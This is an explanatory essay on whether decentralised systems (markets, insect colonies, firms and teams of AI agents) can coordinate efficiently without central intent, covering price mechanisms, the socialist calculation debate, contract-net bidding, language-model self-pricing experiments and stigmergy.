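# Whether decentralised systems can coordinate efficiently without a central intent, and what that means for designing multi-agent AI

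## What counts as central intent, and what counts as efficient

Economists study coordination in markets, biologists in insect colonies, organisation theorists in firms and computer scientists in networks of machines. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) surveys these fields and gives a definition that fits all of them: coordination is managing dependencies between activities. Under this definition, activities that don't affect each other need no coordination.

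Some coordinated systems, such as building firms, have an obvious manager. A termite colony doesn't, yet it builds elaborate structures, stores food and sends out foraging expeditions without any termite having any idea of the result. Economists and biologists have long asked whether a system can coordinate efficiently with nobody in charge of the whole. Developers who build teams of AI agents now face this question in practice, since they must decide whether to put one agent in charge or let the agents organise the work among themselves.

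An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that observes, decides and acts, such as a shopper, an ant or a company. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. A lead agent, or orchestrator, is an AI agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Cursor, which makes programming tools, gives this job to "planner" agents, which split a goal and delegate the parts to "worker" agents that generally run on cheaper models. A peer team divides the work without a lead agent.

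People usually call a system without a manager "decentralised", but the word is ambiguous. It can describe a termite colony, where no plan exists anywhere, Wikipedia, where editors choose their own tasks under shared norms, or AI agents that choose their own tasks in pursuit of a goal set by a developer. A claim that is true of one of these systems may well be false of the others.

### Goal, decisions and rules

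Most of the ambiguity goes away if we separate the goal, the decisions and the rules. Central intent means that one party holds a goal for the whole system and steers by it. Central control means that one party makes or approves the decisions while the system runs. Central design means that one party sets the rules beforehand, then leaves the decisions to others. A football league has a central design, in its rulebook and fixture list, but it doesn't tell teams how to play, and the two sides in any match want opposite results.

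Central intent is the hardest of these to recognise, because it need not be in anyone's mind. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Ismael (2010) describes a ship that reaches its destination even though every sailor follows a simple script and no sailor or officer has a picture of the whole voyage. In each cycle, the crew takes sightings and plots the ship's position on a map, the officers compare it with the destination, and commands go out to the sails and rudder. Unlike in a termite colony, information about the whole system comes together in one place, the map, and instructions go out from there. Ismael considers that enough to make the ship a system that steers by a plan.

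Her slime mould example shows why the instructions matter as well as the information. When food runs short, the mould's separate cells release a chemical, and the cells it reaches produce more of it. This forms a spiral gradient. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration, so the cells gather at the centre, where they grow into a stalk and cap. The gradient gives every cell information about the whole population, but no part of the mould compares that information with a goal and sends out orders.

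Five familiar systems come out differently on the three tests.

| System | One goal for the whole? | One party deciding as it runs? | One party setting the rules beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No, each participant has their own | No | Partly: legislatures, courts and central banks |
| Ant colony | No | No | No, natural selection shaped the ants' local rules |
| Firm | Yes, at least officially | Yes, managers at each level | Yes |
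| AI team under a lead agent | Yes, from the people who set the task | Yes, the lead agent | Yes, the developers |
| Peer team of AI agents | Yes if all have the same task, no if each serves a different user | No | Yes, the developers |

Some of these entries are arguable, such as the firm's single goal. Malone and Crowston point out that managers may draw money and staff towards themselves to gain power, which harms the organisation as a whole. The market's entry is "partly" because many bodies wrote its rules over a long time, and none wrote all of them.

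AI teams rarely lack central intent, because somebody has to give them a task. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents received a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose for themselves where to look. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, a separate agent judged whether each reported vulnerability was new and real, so even this team of peers had a little central control. A team lacks a common goal only when its agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) sets up such cases, where several users' agents share a compute budget, for example, or the money for a group food order. Each agent serves its own user, and nobody has decided what the group as a whole should aim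 for.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's two computer-checked 2026 proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had the same goal but divided the work differently. For the September proof, dozens of agents, with some direction from a researcher, worked from a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement or look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. For the November proof, the developers named one lead agent and 999 helpers, told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and gave no other guidance on how to organise. They also supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, the tools and a shared database.

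The September graph illustrates what central design can do without central control. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), Columbia University's description of the platform that held the graph, attributes the failure of earlier attempts to agents that lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The graph pooled information about the whole project, much as the ship's map does, without giving the agents orders. They read it and decided for themselves what to do.

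### Decentralised systems and self-organising ones

INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Leaders Count on Self-Organisation?*, which draws on research by the strategy professor Phanish Puranam, sorts systems by how influence is structured. In a decentralised organisation, many people make the decisions, but influence is still global because norms, incentives, hiring practices and governance shape what everyone does. In a purely self-organising system, no person, team or overarching structure guides the whole, and the pattern comes only from local interactions. A flock of birds is the standard example, since each bird responds only to the birds near it.

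By this test, markets are decentralised but not purely self-organising, because property rights, contracts, currency and courts affect every participant. The same is true of Valve, a video game company whose employees choose their projects and form their own teams. Valve's founder helped design that arrangement and still shapes it, particularly through hiring. The article calls this a "hidden hand", meaning influence that works through the design of the system, with few overt commands.

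Self-organisation ordinarily means order that arises from local interactions, with no party assigning the roles. The pure version in Puranam's *Seeking Self-Organization in Self-Governing Systems* (2025) also rules out any global structure, even one that nobody designed, such as a custom that a whole village follows. Puranam accepts that many famous cases of people organising themselves do not qualify, because they turn out to have informal leaders or consensus procedures. He therefore separates order that local interactions produce directly ("Level 0") from order that comes from a global structure which itself grew out of local interactions ("Level 1").

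Decentralised autonomous organisations look like a case of Level 1. Their members govern them through blockchain votes weighted by token holdings, and their founders meant them to work without hierarchy. INSEAD Knowledge reports evidence from thousands of these organisations that influence is concentrating again among a few people who accumulate tokens. Central power can therefore grow even in a system designed to prevent it, so a developer who leaves out a lead agent has no guarantee that the team will stay without one.

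The article is also rightly cautious about lessons from biology. Ants' local rules work well because colonies with worse rules died out over a very long time, so we see only the survivors. Organisations have not gone through the same selection, and people who interact locally with no coordinating structure may end up with useful order, or with silos and duplicated effort. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that even mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce segregated neighbourhoods that no resident intended. Such segregation is a form of order, so judging whether an order is good requires a separate standard.

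### Three standards of efficiency

Observers can judge whether a system with no goal is efficient by applying a standard from outside it. Malone and Crowston note that participants in a market pursue their own benefit, while observers judge the market by overall criteria, such as how well it satisfies consumers or how fairly it distributes resources. Observers can choose from at least three such criteria.

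An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A stricter standard is how close the outcome comes to the full-information optimum, the best result a planner could achieve if it knew everything the agents collectively know, without using any resources to learn it. The third standard is output minus the messages, time, computation and repeated work that go into coordinating the agents' actions.

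With numbers added, Malone and Crowston's example of three workshop workers who need the same machine shows how Pareto efficiency differs from the full-information optimum. Suppose each job takes an hour. Waiting costs Ana $10 an hour, Ben $20 and Chloe $60, and they arrive in that order. Under first come, first served, Ana loses nothing, Ben loses $20 and Chloe, who waits two hours, loses $120, for a total of $140. If the workers cannot pay one another, this is Pareto efficient, because every other order makes either Ana or Ben wait longer. But a planner who knew the three figures could reach the full-information optimum of $40 by taking Chloe first, then Ben, then Ana.

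However, somebody has to find out those figures, and the better schedule beats the queue only if finding them out costs less than $100. If a manager can do it for $30, the better schedule costs $70 in total. If it takes a meeting that costs $120 in lost work, the total is $160, and the workshop would have done better to keep the queue.

The queue is no longer Pareto efficient if the workers can pay each other. Chloe could offer Ana $70 to swap places, which would leave each of them $50 better off and Ben unaffected. A claim that an arrangement is efficient therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard is being used and which bargains the parties can make.

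The full-information optimum is usually hypothetical for human groups, but researchers can approximate it for AI agents by giving one agent all the information that a group holds in pieces. Anthropic did this, and 冷眸 reports that when each agent held only part of the relevant information, groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all of it.

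Net output takes more care to measure, as the search for software vulnerabilities shows. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities with about 27 million output tokens (the units of text a model writes), or roughly 100,000 tokens per vulnerability. Agents working separately on areas fixed in advance found 21 with about 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per vulnerability. Around half of the coordinating group's finds lay outside the core directories that the separate agents were confined to. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability, so the group's advantage came from its freedom to look elsewhere.

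Efficiency also depends on how much a system loses when part of it fails. Formal models by Malone and Smith, which Malone and Crowston summarise, count these losses as "vulnerability" costs, alongside production and coordination costs. In these models, decentralised markets had higher coordination costs than centralised schemes but lost less when a processor broke down. Comparing the two only when nothing fails will therefore favour centralised systems.

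### Kinds of dependency

How much effort coordination takes depends a good deal on how the tasks affect one another. The simplest dependency is a shared resource, like the machine in the workshop. Malone and Crowston list several ways to manage it: a queue, an order of priority, a budget of preassigned slots, a manager's decision, or bidding. Only some of these need a centre while the work is going on, so sharing a resource does not by itself determine whether the system is centralised.

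In a sequence, one task uses what another produces, so the output has to be ready, reach the next worker, and be usable on arrival. *Coordination Theory* (Crowston, Rubleske and Howison, 2005) uses the example of a restaurant, where the waiter's job is largely to manage the sequence between cooking and eating. The waiter takes the order so that the meal is one the diner wants, and carries the plate to the table. The waiter also has to know when the food is ready, so either the kitchen staff signal with a shout, a bell or a pager, or the waiter spends time checking.

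Mutual adjustment is harder because each task depends on how the other turns out. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* gives the example of two engineers designing a car, one the engine and the other the body. The parts have to fit together, and having one engineer finish first does not solve the problem, since the body may then require a different engine. Both engineers have to keep revising their designs as the other's changes.

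The sociologist James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Pooled units contribute to the same organisation but exchange no work, and common standards are enough to coordinate them. Sequential units need a plan. Reciprocal units, whose outputs are each other's inputs, need mutual adjustment. Thompson also held that organisations group positions to minimise coordination costs, and *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) sets out the order of priority. Organisations first put reciprocally dependent positions together in a small local group with some autonomy, and then group sequentially dependent ones. They group similar positions and rely on standard rules only where neither dependency exists.

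Thompson described dependencies between units of an organisation, whereas Malone and Crowston place them between tasks. Crowston and colleagues find this useful in practice because an analyst can model what happens when a task moves from one worker to another. For example, if one engineer designs both the engine and the body, the parts still have to fit, but the engineer doesn't have to message anyone about it.

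Anthropic's study showed the contrast between independent and dependent work in AI teams. Agents can search different files for vulnerabilities at the same time with little need to consult each other. 冷眸 reports that when tasks depended on one another, adding agents did not automatically speed up the work, and groups sometimes reduced conflict by separating their parts completely. Agents then send fewer messages, but the parts still have to work together at the end.

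## Prices: coordination among people who share no goal

When Chloe pays Ana $70 for her place in the queue, the workshop's schedule improves even though neither of them is trying to improve it. For much of the twentieth century, economists argued about whether prices like this one could coordinate a whole economy, and whether a planner could do so without them.

### The socialist calculation debate

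The modern form of the argument dates from *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned every mine, factory and machine would decide what to do with them. He accepted that citizens could swap their rations, perhaps one cigar for five cigarettes, and that officials could learn from these trades what people wanted. But nobody would buy or sell iron or machinery, so these would have no prices. Officials deciding whether to build a railway might know how much transport it would save and how much iron, coal and labour it would use, but they would have no common unit for comparing the two.

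Hours of labour would not work as the unit. In Mises's example, two products each take ten hours to make, including the time spent producing their raw material, but one uses two units of the material and the other only one. If the material is scarce, the product that uses more of it is more costly to society, and the hours don't show this. Mises conceded that if an economy never changed, planners could in principle copy the market's last arrangement and repeat it forever, but he thought no real economy was like that.

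In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed with Mises that planners need prices, but thought they could find them without a market in capital goods. A planning board would announce a price for every input, starting with random prices if necessary. Factory managers would treat the prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

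Lange's scheme is less centralised than it may seem, because the board sets the rules and the prices but managers decide what to make and how. The board also doesn't have to calculate the prices directly. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had worked out that doing so for just 100 people and 700 goods would mean solving 70,699 simultaneous equations.

Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, first replied to Lange in *Socialist Calculation III* (1940). He granted that trial and error might work if conditions stayed roughly constant. But when conditions change, he argued, buyers and sellers can alter a market price as soon as they notice, whereas a planning board has to wait for reports, check them and notify everyone. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, ignoring differences of quality, time and place. And many goods, such as ships and specialised machines,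 are made to order, so there is no standing supply and demand for the board to balance.

His most interesting objection is that Lange's managers must produce at the lowest cost, but nobody knows that cost in advance and people have to keep discovering it. In a market, anyone who thinks they have a cheaper method can risk their own money and undercut the existing producers. If the board fixes the price, that person has to convince the board first.

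Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into a general argument about knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot". But that person also needs to know how his decisions fit in with everyone else's, and Hayek thought a price was often enough for this.

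Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and people who use it start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and so on through the economy. Almost none of these people know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. Hayek thought tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without an order, though he didn't expect their adjustments to be perfect.

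Nearly thirty years after his original article, Lange answered "so what's the trouble?", arguing that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device from before the electronic age, one that overshoots and may never settle. He still saw a use for markets in problems too large for any computer. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the question in light of later computing.

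Faster computers overcome Pareto's objection but not Hayek's argument of 1945, because the computer still needs data that only the shipper and the machine's owner have. But if a central party can easily observe whatever the local parties know, Hayek's argument gives much less reason to leave decisions to them.

The Soviet economy's failure is strong evidence against command planning but less direct evidence against Lange's proposal, so it does not settle the matter either. In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet adviser, wrote that the government set 22 million prices and blamed this for chronic shortages. But Soviet planners allocated goods mainly by command and did not follow Lange's rule of moving each price until supply met demand.

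### A price worked by hand

To see what Lange's board would do, suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, share 12 units of computing time. In dollars, *x* units are worth ln *x* to A, 2 ln *x* to B and 3 ln *x* to C, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit is therefore worth less to an agent than the one before.

An agent with weight *w* that already has *x* units values a little more time at *w*/*x* per unit. At price *p* it therefore asks for *w*/*p* units, the amount at which *w*/*x* equals *p*. An auctioneer starts at a price of $1, adds up the requests, and changes the price by 0.05 times the excess demand (the total requested minus 12). Agents receive no time until the price settles.

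| Round | Price | A asks for | B asks for | C asks for | Total | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 8.57 | −3.43 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 11.35 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 2.02 | 4.03 | 6.05 | 12.09 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 5.99 | 11.98 | −0.02 |

The price settles at $0.50, with shares of 2, 4 and 6 units. Each agent then values a little more time at $0.50 per unit, so no transfer between them could raise the total value. This allocation is the full-information optimum, with a total value of about 8.84, compared with 8.32 if each agent received 4 units.

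Each agent needed to know only its own weight and the current price. The auctioneer needed to know only that there were 12 units and how many the agents had asked for.

The auctioneer did need a small enough step size, however. Close to the final price, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 24*k*, where *k* is the step. With *k* = 0.05 that is −0.2, so the error changes sign and shrinks to a fifth. With *k* = 0.1 it is −1.4, and the error grows. If the price starts again from $1 with this larger step, it ends up jumping between about $0.36 and $0.84 forever. Lange later admitted that he had assumed his procedure would converge. For these three agents it converges only if the step is below about 0.083, and an auctioneer who doesn't know how strongly demand responds to price can't work out that limit.

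### When the outcome is efficient

In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys what they most prefer among the things they can afford, and supply equals demand. The first welfare theorem is that any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if everyone takes prices as given, there is a market for everything anyone cares about, and everyone would always prefer slightly more of something.

The proof is short. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something they wanted more. Adding these up, the new allocation costs more than the old one. But both divide the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the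 same, which is a contradiction. (With production, the proof also uses the fact that firms already maximise profit at those prices.)

The condition that participants take prices as given fails easily when there are few of them. In the computing example, suppose C asks for time as if its weight were 2 instead of 3. The price falls to about $0.42, and C gets 4.8 units for $2 instead of 6 units for $3. C's value minus its payment rises from 2.38 to 2.71, but the total value to the three agents falls from 8.84 to 8.72. In a market with thousands of agents, C would hardly affect the price and would have little reason to pretend.

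The condition about markets fails when there are externalities, such as pollution that harms people who have no say in the sale. Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, which can leave an agent with no money without any computing time, however useful that time would be to it. The theorem also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, or that trial and error will find one.

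### How many messages prices need

Hayek's claim that prices economise on knowledge later became a mathematical result. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, trace it through Leonid Hurwicz to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974). The question was how many numbers someone must announce to prove that an allocation is Pareto efficient, if each person can check only the part that concerns them. In economies with divisible goods and convex preferences (roughly, people prefer mixtures to extremes), no method needs fewer numbers than announcing the prices and the allocation.

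The result covers only methods in which a small error in a number causes a small error in its meaning. Without this restriction, someone could cheat by packing many numbers into the digits of one. James Jordan showed in 1982 that the price mechanism is the only method of this minimum size that also leaves nobody worse off than if they had not traded.

In the computing example, the announcement contains three numbers: the price and two of the shares, since the third share is whatever remains. Each agent then checks that it wants its share at that price. The agents could also have sent their weights to a planner using three numbers, so prices don't reduce communication here. They do when preferences are more complicated. If the value of computing time to each agent could follow any diminishing curve, fully describing even one agent's preferences could take an unlimited number of figures, while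 the announcement would still need three.

Segal (2006) makes clear in a survey that these results apply only to verifying an efficient allocation. Finding one may take many rounds, as it did in the table.

Pricing also becomes much less simple when goods are worth more together. Suppose one job needs two machines at the same time and is worth $10, while another can run on either machine alone and is worth $6. The efficient choice is to give both machines to the $10 job, but no pair of separate prices achieves this. Each machine would have to cost at least $6 to keep the owner of the $6 job from buying one, so the pair would cost at least $12, which is more than the $10 job is worth. The auctioneer needs to price the bundle as well, for example by charging $7 for one machine and $9 for both.

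With *L* different items there are 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles, which is more than a billion when *L* is 30. Nisan and Segal proved that when bidders may value the bundles in any way, every procedure that finds the best allocation must in effect discover a price for each bundle, even if all the bidders are honest. Even a procedure that only approximates the best allocation needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items if it is to guarantee a better result than selling everything as a single lot.

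This limits markets, but a planner would face the same limit because they would have to collect the same information. Both do better when preferences have a known structure. If the items are substitutes in a particular technical sense, each can have its own price, and participants can find those prices with a reasonable number of messages. If the items are identical, an exact solution may need *L* numbers, but an arbitrarily good approximation needs only on the order of log *L* bits.

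The practical issue for designers is therefore how much the value of one part depends on who has the others. Computing time and independent bug reports can have separate prices, but the engine and car body from the previous section are much harder to price separately because each may be worth little without a matching part.

### Traders who bid at random

All the theory so far assumes that people choose sensibly. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much that assumption matters in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They ran five simulated markets in which six buyers and six sellers could make or accept offers at any time. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. The traders were programs that picked their offers at random, with no memory, learning or strategy.

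In one version of the market, the programs could offer any price from 1 to 200. In the other, buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. Gode and Sunder measured what share of the possible gains from trade each version achieved, and compared the programs with student traders.

| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved, lowest to highest market |
|---|---|
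| Random, losses allowed | 49% to 90% |
| Random, losses forbidden | 97% to 99.9% |
| Students | 90% to 100% |

If a buyer values something at $10 and a seller can make it for $4, any sale between them creates $6 of gain. The price only determines how they divide it, so random prices alone don't reduce the total. The total gain falls when the wrong people trade. Suppose there is also a buyer with a value of $6 and a seller with a cost of $8. If the $10 buyer deals with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer deals with the $4 seller, the two sales create only $4 in total, instead of the $6 from the first pair alone. Forbidding traders from making losses makes this less likely, because the $10 buyer can bid higher than the $6 buyer and the $4 seller can ask for less than the $8 seller.

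Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of a market can partly replace the rationality of its traders. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten disputed part of this in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997). They showed that the random traders' average price was near equilibrium because of the shapes of the original markets' supply and demand curves. With other shapes, the average price could be far from equilibrium, and simple traders that learned from recent offers did better. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat argued in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2007) that the rule against trading at a loss is a form of rationality, which the experimenters had built into the traders.

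I think

A ban on losses is meaningful only if a seller can judge, at least roughly, the lowest price at which it can do a job, such as $4. Gode and Sunder gave their programs exact values and costs. Real bidders have to work theirs out, which has proved seriously difficult for AI agents.

### Announce, bid, award

Computer scientists were using bids to assign work to machines long before language models. Reid Smith described the best-known method in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), for networks of computers with different abilities or information, such as sensors tracking vehicles across an area. The method has three steps.

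1. **Announce.** A computer with a task to hand out, the manager, broadcasts a short description of it, with the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Computers that are free compare the announcements they have received and bid on a task that suits them, describing their relevant abilities.
3. **Award.** The manager picks the best bid and gives that computer the contract. The contractor does the work and reports back.

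A contractor can also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too, so no computer is permanently in charge. The protocol doesn't need money, since a manager can choose a contractor by location or ability instead of price. Its main weakness is that managers decide one task at a time. A manager may award a contract just before a much better bidder becomes free, and a bidder may commit to a task just before a more suitable one appears.

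### Whether language models can price their own work

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) examines what bidding could add when the workers are language models. In its theoretical model, a buyer can use a cheap agent, an expensive one that is better on average, or both. Suppose a finished task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and the expensive agent costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the other. After costs, always using the cheap agent yields $4 on average, while always using the expensive one or always running both yields $5.

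Now suppose each agent knows before bidding whether it can do a given task. The cheap agent takes every task it can do, the expensive agent takes the tasks only it can do, and neither agent attempts the rest. The average yield rises to $7.30. All of the improvement comes from information the agents have about themselves and the buyer lacks. Bidding adds little if the bids contain only information the buyer could have looked up.

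Language models may not have any such private knowledge, because there are only a few leading models and whoever runs them can test them all. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that nobody can fully predict from a model's general record how it will do on a specific task. They add that an agent also includes tools, stored information and software, which an outside buyer may not be able to inspect.

Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well AI models could predict their own performance. They gave six models from the second half of 2025 descriptions of 93 real software bugs. For each bug, each model estimated its chance of fixing it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these estimates with actual runs, then converted the estimates into bids in a simulated auction.

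| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
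| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models had similar success rates but differed in how confident they were. Only the two Claude models forecast more accurately than assigning every bug the same average chance would have. All six underestimated how many tokens they would need, Gemini by a factor of about 31.

In the auction, each model bid alone against a secret maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. It won if its bid was below the maximum, and it paid a $2 penalty if it then failed. The break-even bid is the token cost plus the expected penalty, all divided by the chance of success. If the tokens cost 10 cents, a model that estimates its chance of success at 93% should bid about $0.26, while one that estimates 63% should bid about $1.33, which can never win. This is why GPT-5.2 won so rarely, although it fixed as many bugs as Gemini. It earned about $0.006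 per task, but would have earned $0.385 with perfect predictions of which bugs it could fix.

Gemini was overconfident but still earned the most of the six models, at $0.303 per task. The auction's design limited the harm from its overconfidence, since most of the bugs were fixable and there were no rival bidders for it to push aside.

Showing each model a summary of its results on the other bugs raised average predicted success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average profit fell slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model's predictions can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to which bugs it will fail to fix, and the gains in the theoretical model depend on predicting which ones.

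Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a working market in which the six models competed for 50 of the bugs. A scoring rule chose the winner by combining each model's asking price, stated chance of success and expected cost. The winner submitted one fix and could not run any tests. If the fix failed, a different model could try once.

| Method | Bugs fixed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
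| Market, repeated | 23 |
| Market, with models shown their past records | 28 |
| One model assigning the work to all six | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with a retry | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, able to run tests and revise | 37 |

Two runs of the same market differed by six bugs, a larger gap than the one between the market and central assignment, or between the first run and GPT-5.2 alone. So the experiment doesn't show whether bidding is better or worse than having one model assign the work. Fradkin and Krishnan think the first run's lead over GPT-5.2 came mainly from using several models, which central assignment can do too. They blame the weaker second run largely on Gemini, whose confident bids won it work that other models would have done better. The ability to run tests made more difference than any of these factors.

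Krishnan's follow-up, *Why Coase needs Hayek* (Strange Loop Canon), is more favourable to markets but has only 15 tasks. Its title refers to Ronald Coase, who explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of using markets. The market and a single strong model both averaged 7.2 out of 10, but the market cost $1.34 in total and the single model cost $1.69. A lead agent that divided each task among three workers averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second model could try after the first had failed, but much of that lead came from one probability question. On the five coding tasks, which often needed one consistent design, the single model won two and tied a third, while the lead agent and the market won one each. In 4 of the market's 15 coding runs, no model took the job.

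Bidding may work better when the bidders are companies that can learn from many past jobs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an auction in which companies that run language models compete to answer users' queries at a guaranteed quality. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. In the paper's example, two companies charge $0.06 and $0.07 per token, although their costs are $0.01 and $0.04. If both bid their true costs, the cheaper company wins and receives $0.04, so the user saves $0.02 per token.

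Each company does best by bidding honestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives if it wins. The companies don't need to know their costs exactly at the start, since they can improve their estimates as they serve more queries. They also only have to estimate an average over many queries, which is much easier than predicting whether one model will fix a particular bug.

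## Shared surroundings: coordination through traces that others respond to

Prices and bids are messages that somebody has to send, but termites rebuilding a damaged nest seem to manage without them. Each termite appears to work alone, yet the nest is as orderly as if they had agreed on a plan, and biologists argued for decades about why. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe two camps. One treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, which gave the puzzle a name without explaining it. The other, led by the French biologist Étienne Rabaud, held that any cooperation between insects was accidental.

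In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites coordinate their building through the nest itself. When a termite adds a pellet of soil, the changed nest prompts the next action, by the same termite or another. He called this stigmergy, from the Greek for "sting" and "work". *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) extends the idea to agents of any kind, whose work leaves a trace in the environment that stimulates more work. The agents don't need a plan or a manager, and they don't have to meet.

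### What termites and wasps respond to

Termites start a pillar by dropping pellets at random. The pellets are soaked in pheromone, a chemical that other termites can smell. Once one heap happens to reach a critical size, its smell attracts termites carrying more pellets, which make the smell stronger. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000) point out in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* that this works only if there are enough builders. Pheromone fades, and if termites pass too rarely, it is gone before the next one arrives. Below a critical density no pillars appear, so a colony that loses half its builders may build none, rather than half as many.

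The termites' trace varies only in strength. Other insects respond to different traces with different actions, which Theraulaz and Bonabeau call qualitative stigmergy. One species of solitary mud wasp builds a funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the shape of each finished stage is the cue to begin the next. In 1978 the biologist A. P. Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel just after the third stage. The hole resembled the bare entrance where building normally starts, so the wasp, which had no record of its overall progress, built a second funnel on top of the first.

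Paper wasps face a harder problem, because several of them may add cells to the same comb at once. They are about ten times as likely to add a cell in a corner that already has three walls as at a site with only two (the measured probabilities are 0.55 and 0.057). Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that built whenever they met either kind of site, and the comb was ragged, with several lobes. When the simulated wasps used the measured probabilities, the comb was round, as in nature. Both groups followed the same rules and differed only in how often they applied them, so it is hard to predict what a colony will build from its rules alone.

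### Ants on a bridge

Many ants mark the ground with pheromone as they walk, and other ants tend to follow the marks. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues tested how this affects a colony of Argentine ants by connecting its nest to food with a bridge that split into two equally long branches. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) reproduces the results of a typical trial, in which the ants used both branches at first, but within half an hour most of the traffic was on one of them.

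Deneubourg's team fitted a formula to these choices. If *U* ants have crossed by the upper branch and *L* by the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

(20 + *U*)² / ((20 + *U*)² + (20 + *L*)²).

Adding 20 to each count keeps the first few choices close to random, and squaring the results makes a lead grow. With 10 crossings on the upper branch and 5 on the lower, the next ant has a 59% chance of going up. With 100 and 50, the ratio is the same but the chance is 75%. If ants followed the trails in proportion to the crossings, the chance would be 67% in both cases, and a random lead would tend to persist without growing.

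When the branches are equally long, it makes no difference which one the colony chooses. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reports an experiment in which one branch was longer. The first ants back at the nest are those that took the short branch in both directions, so for a while the short branch has more pheromone on it, and the ants that leave next tend to choose it. Drawings made four and eight minutes after the experimenters placed the bridge show the colony settling on the short branch, although no ant had compared the two lengths.

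In 18 other trials, the experimenters offered only the long branch at first and added a branch half its length 30 minutes later. The colony stayed on the long one. Deneubourg's formula suggests why. After 100 crossings by the long branch and none by the short one, the next ant has only a 2.7% chance of trying the short branch, and after 300 crossings the chance is 0.4%. A planner who could see both branches would switch at once. The ants kept to the long branch even though they were following the same rule that finds the shortest path when both branches open together.

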